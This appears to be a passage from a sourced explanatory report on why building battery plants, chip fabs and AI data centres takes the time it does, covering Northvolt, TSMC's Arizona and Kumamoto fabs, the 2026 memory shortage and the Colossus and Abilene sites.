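If each production step has a yield of 93 per cent, only 48 per cent of the cells started end up usable. Scrap is expensive because materials make up most of the cost of a cell. If materials cost $50 for each kilowatt-hour of cells started, they cost about $103 for each good kilowatt-hour at that yield, compared with $61 at an overall yield of 82 per cent. A plant with a low yield may lose more money the faster it runs. New cell plants commonly scrap a third or more of what they make at first, while good established plants scrap well under a tenth.

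### Northvolt

Northvolt, a Swedish company founded in 2016 by two former Tesla executives, was Europe's best-funded attempt to make battery cells without an Asian parent company. It raised about $15 billion in equity, loans and public support. Its orders from Volkswagen, BMW and the lorry maker Scania were said to be worth more than $50 billion.

Northvolt's main plant was in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, where hydroelectric power is cheap. It made its first cell in December 2021 and began shipping to customers in 2022. The first phase had a nominal capacity of 16 GWh a year, but in 2023 it produced about 0.08 GWh, or 0.5% of that, enough for roughly 1,000 cars.

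BMW cancelled a €2 billion order with Northvolt in June 2024. The company sought protection from its creditors in the United States that November, with about $30 million in cash and $5.8 billion in debt, and filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. Scania had struggled to get enough cells from Northvolt, according to the IEA, and bought the company's industrial battery division in 2025.

Northvolt had bought much of its machinery from Chinese and Korean suppliers and relied on their engineers to help set it up. Few of its workers had made battery cells before. It was also trying to produce its own electrode material, developing recycling and planning factories in Germany and Canada while its first plant still could not make good cells in quantity. Peter Carlsson, its chief executive, later accepted that the company had been too ambitious about timing.

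Northvolt might have succeeded with more time. Production was rising before the end, and the Asian companies had made their early mistakes on smaller lines for less demanding products. But customers had planned new cars around Northvolt's delivery dates, and investors were paying for a large plant that sold very little. More money in 2022 would have bought more equipment, which the company did not lack. Experienced operators would have helped more, and running a single small plant until its yield was acceptable might have too.

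Even experienced manufacturers don't always build quickly in Europe. CATL started building a plant in Thuringia, Germany, in October 2019 and made its first cells there in December 2022, more than three years later.

### Too many cars

Chinese companies and local governments kept adding car plants after demand began to slow. Tesla cut its prices in China in late 2022 and again in January 2023, and competitors followed. Several younger carmakers, including WM Motor and Neta, entered insolvency proceedings. The IEA reports that the price war squeezed margins and pushed companies to seek better returns abroad, and China's electric-car exports doubled in 2025 to more than 2.5 million.

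Exports now account for all of the industry's growth. Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) puts exports of new energy vehicles at 4.61 million in the first ten months of 2026, up 130 per cent. Total sales, including exports, rose by only about 1.5 million, so sales inside China must have fallen by roughly 1.1 million, or 10 per cent. One cause was that the government reduced tax breaks for buyers. BYD sold 1.4 per cent fewer vehicles from January to November than a year earlier. Retail sales of all cars in China were down 25 per cent in November, according to Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026).

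The car industry's profit margin also fell, from 4.3 per cent in 2024 to 3.3 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, with a record low of 1.4 per cent in September, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026). Cui Dongshu, head of the China Passenger Car Association, blames mainly price wars. His figures suggest that rising costs mattered at least as much, because revenue per vehicle rose by 5.8 per cent while cost per vehicle rose by 7 per cent. However, a shift towards more expensive models could be hiding some price cuts. In October, Shu (2026) reported in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition* that the price war was cooling as regulators tightened their oversight.

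Some of the new capacity abroad is idle too. Chinese carmakers used only about 20 per cent of their capacity for battery-electric cars in Thailand in 2025, and less than 15 per cent in Indonesia.

Battery makers went through a similar glut in 2023, when the price of lithium iron phosphate cells in China roughly halved, but grid storage has since become another large market for them. Sales of grid-storage batteries more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while sales of vehicle batteries rose by 37 per cent. Total battery output rose by 61 per cent, a rate at which it would double in about a year and a half. At this year's growth rate, vehicle output would take more than six years to double.

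## Why does an advanced chip factory still take years?

Battery makers need dry air, clean machinery and days of waiting for test results. A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, has stricter versions of all three requirements. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) reports that C. C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Wei was speaking about possible competitors, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and industry records broadly support his estimate.

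### From permits to full output

A large fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building. These figures come from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on almost 300 fabs, in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest. Construction takes 30–40 million hours of work, equivalent to 7,500 to 10,000 people working full time for two years.

In the table below, the first row uses Exyte's estimates and the last uses Wei's. The other rows are rough ranges, because companies rarely publish dates for each stage.

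| Stage | Typical duration | What it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 6–13 months in Taiwan, 14–20 in the US | Early construction |
| Foundations and structure | 6–15 months | Detailed design |
| Cleanroom, gas, water and power systems | 6–12 months | Late structural work, first tools |
| Tool installation | 6–12 months for a first production line | Cleanroom work elsewhere, qualification |
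| Qualification and first wafers | 6–12 months | Later tool installation |
| Ramp | 12–24 months | Installation of further tools |

American fabs need many permits, mostly for air, water and chemicals. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reported that Clean Air Act permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large project. It also warned that federal subsidies might trigger full environmental reviews, which had averaged four and a half years. Congress exempted some fabs from those reviews in 2024.

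The foundations have to keep the building very still, because the machines inside print patterns a few billionths of a metre wide. Vibrations from passing lorries or even footsteps can blur these patterns, so builders pour thick slabs, space the columns closely and separate the cleanroom floor from the rest of the structure.

In the cleanroom, fans push filtered air down through a perforated floor, and pumps and pipes fill the level below. By some estimates, a modern fab uses five million gallons of water a day, and the water that touches wafers must be almost perfectly pure. Crews weld the gas pipes in clean conditions, then flush them and test for leaks and particles. They must finish dusty work in an area before the first tools arrive there, which limits how much construction and tool installation can overlap. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that heavy electrical, plumbing and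 air-handling equipment is often late even when companies order it well in advance.

A large fab has about 2,000 tools, each with around 50 connections for power, gas, water and exhaust, which makes about 100,000 connections in all. Technicians connect and calibrate each tool. Engineers then qualify it by showing that it gives the same result every time, and run wafers through the whole process. Customers must also qualify their own designs on the new line before they buy chips from it.

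### Six hundred fabs

VerWey used an industry database to study about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. That includes tool installation but not earlier permitting or the later ramp-up in output.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
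| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| South-East Asia | 781 | 26 |

Even Japan, the quickest country, took an average of 19 months to build a fab. The slowest region took only a third longer, despite large differences in wages, laws and climate. Size made little difference either. China's largest fabs, which could start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 655 days, slightly less than the average for all Chinese fabs.

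The average time to build an American fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey partly blames permits, but his data are weak evidence for that because they exclude delays before construction. Permits that builders need during construction could still have contributed. Lost experience is at least as plausible an explanation, since the number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s.

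With only 22 fabs, one unusual project can also distort the average. Intel began Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left the building empty when demand was lower than expected, and opened it in 2020. If VerWey's sample includes that plant, it alone raised the American average by more than 100 days.

Exyte's estimates do include permits and design. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives them in months.

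| Region | Permits and design | Construction starts in month | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Builders everywhere start before the design is finished, but an American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one. Eight of those months come from starting construction later and eleven from building more slowly, so faster permits would remove less than half of the gap. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, and Blaschitz says their drawings need only half as much detail as Western ones because the builders already know what to do.

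Exyte's construction times, 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States, are shorter than VerWey's averages for the 2010s, which were 21 and 30. Exyte's figures are meant to cover the time until a plant can start making wafers, but they probably leave out some of the time technicians spend installing and qualifying tools. Exyte may also be describing well-run projects.

Some of the time is lost to inefficiency. McKinsey describes one project that saved eight weeks, mainly by giving managers a single, up-to-date view of progress and risks. That saving is less than a tenth of the average American build time.

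### Why each trial takes months

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each patterned layer they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on it, etch away or add material, then clean and measure the result. An advanced chip may need 80 patterned layers and more than a thousand steps. The usual rule of thumb is a day to a day and a half per layer, so a wafer's cycle time, the time it takes to go through the whole process, is 80 to 120 days.

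Wafers spend much of that time waiting for a free tool. In the simplest model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random,

average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the tool is busy. If a tool is busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is nine times the processing time. At 70 per cent it is 2.3 times. Owners can therefore shorten the cycle by buying more tools than they strictly need, which is expensive when a single tool may cost tens of millions of dollars. They can also let urgent batches, known as "hot lots", go to the front of every queue. This might halve the cycle time for those wafers, but it delays all the others. Neither method can take the cycle below the processing time itself, which for an advanced chip is still weeks.

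A wafer that finishes the process may hold few working chips. The yield depends on the area of the chip and how many serious defects the process leaves. If defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of serious defects per square centimetre. The product AD is the average number of defects on each chip, and e^(−AD) is the probability that a chip has none.

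| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 of the larger chips. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about one of them works, compared with about 29 at 0.1 defects. The same building and tools can produce nearly 25 times as many good chips once engineers remove four fifths of the defects. Real yields are usually better than these estimates, because defects tend to cluster and designers add spare circuits, but defects in a new process still reduce the yield of large chips most.

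As with battery cells, many faults show up only at the end, so engineers learn only as fast as wafers come out. If each round of corrections removes 30 per cent of the remaining defects, going from 0.5 to below 0.1 takes five rounds. At three months a round, that takes 15 months, which is within Wei's range for a ramp. Hot lots that finish in six weeks would cut the total to seven or eight months.

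Running trials in parallel also helps. If engineers test three corrections in separate lots, and each removes 30 per cent of the defects without affecting the others, combining them after one round leaves 34 per cent of the defects (0.7³). Two rounds, or six months, would then be enough. In practice, corrections interfere with one another, and some faults become visible only after engineers have fixed larger ones.

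Engineers also get some results before a wafer is finished. They put small test circuits in the gaps between chips and measure them partway through. "Short-loop" wafers go through only the steps being tested and can produce results within days. Simple memory chips are useful for testing because their cells form a regular grid, so the address of a failed cell shows where the defect is. None of these methods catches every fault caused by interactions between early and later layers.

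A new fab can save a lot of time by copying a process that already works. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan before it moves them abroad. It reported that its first Arizona fab began high-volume production with a yield comparable to that of its Taiwanese plants, so most of the learning had happened before the fab made its first wafer.

### Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC has been building chip factories in Phoenix, Arizona, and Kumamoto, in southern Japan, at the same time. Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab* is the source for the early dates of the first Arizona fab, and DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)* (2026) is the source for the opening of the first Kumamoto plant. Names such as "3 nm" refer to a generation of technology and do not measure any particular part of the chip.

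| | Arizona 1 | Kumamoto 1 | Arizona 2 | Kumamoto 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4 nm | 12–28 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm |
| Construction starts | April 2021 | April 2022 | By December 2022 | By October 2025 |
| Building | Structure complete July 2022 | Opened February 2024 | Complete by April 2025 | Under construction |
| First tools arrive | December 2022 | October 2023 | Planned for late 2026 | |
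| Production | Volume, late 2024 | Volume, end of 2024 | Volume, target second half of 2027 | Start, target December 2028 |

The first Arizona fab took about 43 months from the start of construction to volume production, and the first Kumamoto fab about 32. Tools began to arrive after 20 months in Arizona and 18 in Kumamoto, so most of the difference came afterward, when Arizona needed roughly another 23 months to reach volume production and Kumamoto 14. Kumamoto's older processes are simpler, which explains part of this gap. Arizona also lacked workers skilled at installing the equipment, so in July 2023 TSMC postponed production there from 2024 to 2025 and sent technicians from Taiwan. The plant started production slightly ahead of the revised date.

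Wei also blamed permits. According to TechPowerUp, he complained that every step in Arizona needed one and then took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC hired experts to work out the regulations with local government, a process that produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million. That sum is trivial for TSMC, so the delay mattered more than the expense.

At the second Arizona fab, the building was clearly not on the critical path. Wei announced in April 2025 that it had been finished ahead of schedule (ABC15, *TSMC finishes construction of second chip factory ahead of schedule*), but the first tools were not due until the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half later (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

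In January 2026 TSMC moved the start of volume production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The new date is still later than the original plan from December 2022, which promised production in 2026. If TSMC meets its current dates for installing the first tools and starting volume production, the second fab will get from one to the other in about a year, roughly half as long as the first fab took. TSMC now has trained local crews, which should help.

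TSMC expects to move tools into its third Arizona fab in September 2027 and reach volume production by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The company has committed $265 billion to the site.

The second Kumamoto fab has gone more slowly. In June 2025 Wei blamed the delay on local traffic, according to Fortune (2025). TSMC had planned to make 48,000 wafers a month there with older processes, but in February 2026 it switched to 3 nm, and Japan's government approved the new plan in October. The first phase will make only 6,000 wafers a month, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The change probably suits demand better, but it shows how easily the plan for a plant can become outdated during the three years it takes to build.

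A magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto on 28 July 2026. Builders were back at work on the second fab by the next day, according to Chen (2026, *TSMC*), but technicians at the finished fab next door still had to inspect and recalibrate its tools.

TSMC adds capacity fastest in Taiwan. In October 2026 it was planning another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That is a wait of 15 to 20 months, close to Exyte's figure for Taiwan. TSMC is also converting some of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, though each converted line stops making 5 nm chips.

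### The machines that print the patterns

The most advanced fabs also need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that used in the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, which must be smooth to within a fraction of an atom's width and take months to polish and measure. One machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on three cargo planes and 20 lorries, according to VerWey.

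ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, and a single fab could need nearly a quarter of that number. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month and prints 20 layers on each with EUV needs 600,000 exposures a month. If a machine makes 100 exposures an hour for 600 productive hours a month, it makes 60,000, so the fab needs roughly ten machines. ASML is expanding, but like the makers of large turbines, it can grow only as fast as its specialised suppliers.

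EUV machines are a particular problem for Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are building in Texas. In October 2026 Musk said it aimed to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028, a date he called "very aggressive" (Cherney 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). Asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly, but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Unless ASML makes more machines, speeding up deliveries to Terafab will delay deliveries to other customers.

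The schedule has shortened since April, when Musk was aiming for first production around 2029, according to TrendForce. *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reports that construction had begun by mid-August 2026, and *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reports that crews had poured concrete foundations by late September. Musk is therefore allowing about two years from the start of construction to volume production. American fabs in the 2010s averaged two and a half years just to start production, and most of their owners had made chips before.

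Terafab has some advantages. Intel has joined the project, though neither side has explained what Intel will do. A separate research plant in Austin is due to produce a functioning memory test chip in May or June 2027, so engineers can develop the process while crews build the main plant. Some production in 2028 is possible, but volume production that year would be unlike nearly anything in VerWey's data.

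The full plan is for a million wafers a month after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. About 700,000 would be for memory. If the other 300,000 were for advanced processors, making them would take about 100 EUV machines on the assumptions above, more than ASML would sell in two years at its 2024 rate.

### The memory shortage of 2026

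Memory chips are a good test of whether high prices can bring capacity sooner. AI data centres have bought so much memory that other customers cannot get enough. In November 2026 the head of Micron's Japanese business said customers were receiving about half the DRAM (the main working memory in computers) they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*.

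Memory makers have plenty of money to expand. South Korea's SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80 per cent, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The quarter's profit was about twice the minimum the company planned to spend on capacity in the whole year. Even so, SK Hynix expects the shortage could last through 2030.

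One reason is that memory makers' current capacity depends largely on decisions made several years ago. When memory prices collapsed in 2023, SK Hynix lost money and cut its investment by more than half. Companies that responded to the shortage by starting new fabs in 2026 will mostly have to wait until 2028 or later for the new capacity. Micron plans to move equipment into its new Hiroshima plant only in the second half of 2028. Samsung and SK Hynix also say that increasingly complex manufacturing slows new capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

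Production is also shifting to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside AI processors. Micron has estimated that these need about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of data. Even at full capacity, makers can therefore supply less memory in total than if they had kept making ordinary memory.

Some of the delay is a choice. SK Hynix raised its capacity spending by only about a third in 2026, from roughly 30 trillion won to at least 40 trillion, and plans to return 100 trillion to shareholders, though much of that comes from one-off investment gains. Saleem (2026) reports in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* that the company may add just a sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028, and notes that this could help the plaintiffs in a lawsuit accusing memory makers of fixing prices.

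Companies can hold back expansion without conspiring, however, if they fear a glut. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors were already worrying in July that record spending on AI data centres could end in one. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were about half their mid-year peak, despite its record profits. American toolmakers also feared a glut in 1940, and memory makers have been through several such slumps.

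SK Hynix has reduced the risk of building new fabs by signing long-term agreements that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But most of the memory it has agreed to supply will have to come from existing fabs.

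## How fast are AI data centres being built, and what holds them up?

An AI data centre is one or more buildings filled with processors and the equipment that powers and cools them. American investment in these sites and their hardware and networks reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The companies behind them have the money to build fast, and they want to because they are competing with one another.

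Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures them by IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. These are the dates for three of the best-documented sites.

| | Colossus 1, Memphis | Colossus 2, Memphis | Stargate, Abilene, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
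| Starting point | Empty factory | Existing building | Open land |
| Site work starts | 24 April 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 31 May 2024 |
| First large block running | 2 September 2024 (139 MW) | 19 October 2025 (239 MW) | 26 September 2025 (103 MW) |
| Days from start | 131 | 233 | 483 |
| Later phases | 278 MW, February 2025; 340 MW, July 2025 | 490 MW, April 2026; 946 MW, June 2026; 1,246 MW, November 2026 | 206 MW, December 2025; 412 MW, May 2026; 618 MW, September 2026; 824 MW, November 2026 |

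The dates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the latest figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's current ranking. Many of the power figures are estimates based on cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI warns that real cooling capacity could be half or twice its model's estimate, though the estimates it could check were within a factor of 1.5. Relying on the companies' information alone would be worse, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes.

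### 122 days in an old factory

On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors online in Memphis, Tennessee. He said the work took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI counts nine more days because it starts from when crews added a road to the site.

xAI set up Colossus in 122 days by converting a 750,000-square-foot factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had left empty. The investment firm BOND compared this with the 234 days that builders need for an average American house, but they start with bare ground. The car plants that switched to aircraft engines in 1941 were also conversions, but they had to wait for machine tools, while xAI's machines arrived within weeks.

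The company had almost certainly ordered its processors before work began. An advanced wafer spends 80 to 120 days in the fab, and the chips cut from it still need packaging, testing and assembly into servers, so most of the processors running in Memphis by early September must have been in production before the crews arrived in April. Musk promised to double the site "in a few months", but the date depended on getting 50,000 newer chips.

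xAI has said the doubling took about 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates its completion to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first announcement. Some of the difference may be the time between installing the processors and getting them to work together, since xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 of them.

Electricity was the harder problem. Utilities had indicated that powering the first cluster would take years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview. In June 2024 xAI began bringing in gas generators on trailers, which powered the site while crews built its substations. The grid was supplying 150 MW by May 2025 and probably supplies 300 MW now. Local officials issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, ten months after the first cluster started. Aerial photographs showed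 as many as 35 on the site.

### Turbines across the state line

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but xAI put its power plant just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests the company may have expected faster approval there. xAI bought the site of a former Duke Energy power station, which still had high-voltage lines.

Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025 the state regulator told xAI that its turbines qualified because they sat on trailers and would be temporary. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines, totalling 495 MW, without permits. It estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which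 contribute heavily to smog. In May it asked the court to shut the turbines down. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the turbines are not mobile, since each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long. xAI replied that its data centres could not currently function without the turbines.

On 30 October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and let the case go ahead (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The judge accepted that the regulator had told xAI they were exempt, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court.

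Fines alone would hardly have deterred the company. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so 27 turbines would cost about $1.2 billion over a full year if the court counted one violation per turbine per day. That is less than the AI company Anthropic has agreed to pay each month, $1.25 billion, for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites. An order to switch the turbines off would be far more serious, because Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026. By then, Cleanview had counted 59 turbines in satellite images, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW.

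### Toward a gigawatt

Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. In its *S-1/A*, the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives six months to reach 200 MW, and Epoch AI's dates give almost eight months from land clearing to operation. SpaceX does not define its starting point, but counting back 91 days from Epoch AI's date for the first cluster gives late July, when crews had already been on the site for five months. The company probably started counting when it began installing computers.

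SpaceX compares its 91 and 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on an empty site. This overstates its speed advantage, because both of its projects started with an existing building. Abilene is a fairer test of how fast a well-funded builder can work from open land. Its first building, with almost exactly 100 MW of IT power, took 16 months.

Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, and one of the fastest to approach a gigawatt. It reached 946 MW of IT power less than 16 months after land clearing. Bisnow thought it could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 MW, but it took about eight months to get close. Abilene took 29 months to reach 824 MW. Across the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025, build times ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks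 the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

Other sites in the same programme as Abilene are further behind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* shows no operating capacity at a 2 GW site in nearby Shackelford County in spring 2026. The developer is due to complete the site at the end of 2028.

### What has to be ready

An AI data centre can open only when it has a building, chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, so whichever is ready last determines the opening date. Suppose the building shell takes 7 months, the cooling equipment 10, the chips 12 and the grid connection 48. If fitting everything together takes another 3 months, the site opens after 51 months. Using generators that arrive in 9 months, instead of waiting for the grid, would cut this to 15 months, and the chips would then be the last to arrive.

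In the United States, data centres usually wait longest for a grid connection. Cleanview puts the wait at more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the regional grid that includes it. The utility must study whether its lines can carry the load, then often has to build new lines and wait more than two years for large transformers. American electricity generation grew by only 0.1 per cent a year from 2008 to 2023, according to SpaceX, so utilities had little recent practice in expanding quickly.

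Abilene avoided part of this wait because it already had a 200 MW substation, completed in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which could supply the first two buildings. Its 1 GW substation was unfinished when the first building opened and did not look complete until July 2026.

The shell goes up comparatively quickly. At Abilene, the first one was complete in December 2024, about seven months after land clearing, according to Cleanview's profile of the site. Fitting it out took longer. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks of them in June 2025, and the building was fully running in late September. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes at least 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

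Much of that time is spent installing cables, switchgear and pipes. The supply of electricians limits how fast this work can go, because an American apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. A developer who offers higher wages can attract electricians within weeks, but mostly from other building sites.

Meta has gone furthest in simplifying the shell. Its first five buildings in New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years each. It then started putting up five tents there, each about 125,000 square feet, and expected to finish them within a year, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A tent gives less protection than a permanent building, but when processors cost about $60,000 each, a company may accept that to start using them a year sooner.

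### The price of not waiting

On-site generation is the most important workaround, and builders often pay for it twice, first for temporary turbines and then for a permanent plant. The turbines at Southaven will serve until xAI finishes its permanent gas plant, due in early 2027. Small turbines also burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern power station. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. That is less than two months of Anthropic's payments, so the purchase makes sense if it brings the computers online even one season earlier.

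Few companies could rent turbines as xAI did at the same time. Solaris, the main firm renting turbines to xAI, has committed about 1,140 MW to it, two thirds of its order book. Once one developer has taken those turbines, the next has to wait for manufacturers to make more.

Batteries help because the power that thousands of linked processors draw can change within seconds, faster than a gas turbine can easily adjust its output. They also supply power during short failures. The Colossus sites use Tesla's Megapacks, container-sized batteries on which xAI spent $430 million in 2025. Batteries only store electricity, so they can't replace the turbines.

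Cooling can be temporary too. Colossus 1 started with air-cooled chillers, which are quick to install, and crews later replaced them all with cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that during the change the site's usable IT power fell from 340 to 268 MW for about seven weeks in autumn 2025.

Prefabricated electrical rooms reduce the work on site. Factory workers mount the switchgear, backup batteries and controls in a steel module and test them together, so electricians on site only have to connect it. The electrical work can therefore begin before the building exists, much as shipyards welded deckhouses before laying a keel. But the developer has to settle the design earlier, and the factory still needs the same scarce switchgear and transformers.

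Opening in phases has smaller drawbacks than any of these. Abilene has eight buildings of 103 MW each, and OpenAI could use each one when it was ready. Before the last two opened, the others had provided about 117,500 megawatt-days of available capacity, equal to nearly five months of the whole site at full power. A fab gains less from opening early, because its first wafers may contain few working chips. The main drawback of phasing is that crews have to keep building beside halls full of running computers.

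### Total growth

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled equally fast since August 2024, but the record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months.

Power is a better measure of construction than computing capacity, because some of the growth in computing comes from improved chips. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of about 720 H100 processors per megawatt in September 2024. Colossus 2 now has about 1,180, an improvement of roughly 25 per cent a year. If that rate holds for the industry, the power available to AI computers is growing about 2.6-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.25) and doubles in just under nine months. American wartime aircraft output, measured by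 weight, doubled about as fast for four years.

The amount added each year is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power between them. In September 2026, when it covered 86, it estimated that they held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the 99 hold about half, the world total is about 31 GW, and

capacity added in the past year = 31 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 19 GW

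The true figure may well be higher, since smaller and older sites probably use less efficient chips, which need more power for the same computing. Either way, developers have added more capacity in a year than New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

### Finished machines in a simple shell

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the filing gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the site had cost $18.6 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, when those clusters were running. On these figures, construction accounted for only about 7 per cent of the cost. SpaceX's figure may exclude the power plant, but even at the industry's usual construction cost the share would be only about a quarter. Most of the rest paid for processors,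 memory and networking equipment from other companies.

The 122 days at Colossus therefore measure how fast a company can install finished machines. Chipmakers had spent years building the fabs that made the processors, and the power equipment came from factories with long order backlogs. Crews can also install racks in parallel, since the racks are nearly identical and arrive already tested. This makes data centres one of the easiest kinds of industrial plant to build quickly, provided other companies have already made the equipment.

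In China, the main constraint is the supply of advanced chips. The country's electricity generation has recently grown about twice as fast as America's, and its builders are at least as quick, but Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced chips or the machines that make them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own processors and has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

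## How far can money buy time?

Builders who want to finish sooner usually expect to pay more. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) reports that crews worked on the Pentagon around the clock during the Second World War, and that the building cost $63 million against an original budget of $35 million. It is hard to tell from one building how much of the extra money paid for speed, because plans and prices also change during construction. Studies of many projects are a better guide, and some find that finishing sooner saves money.

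### The time–cost curve

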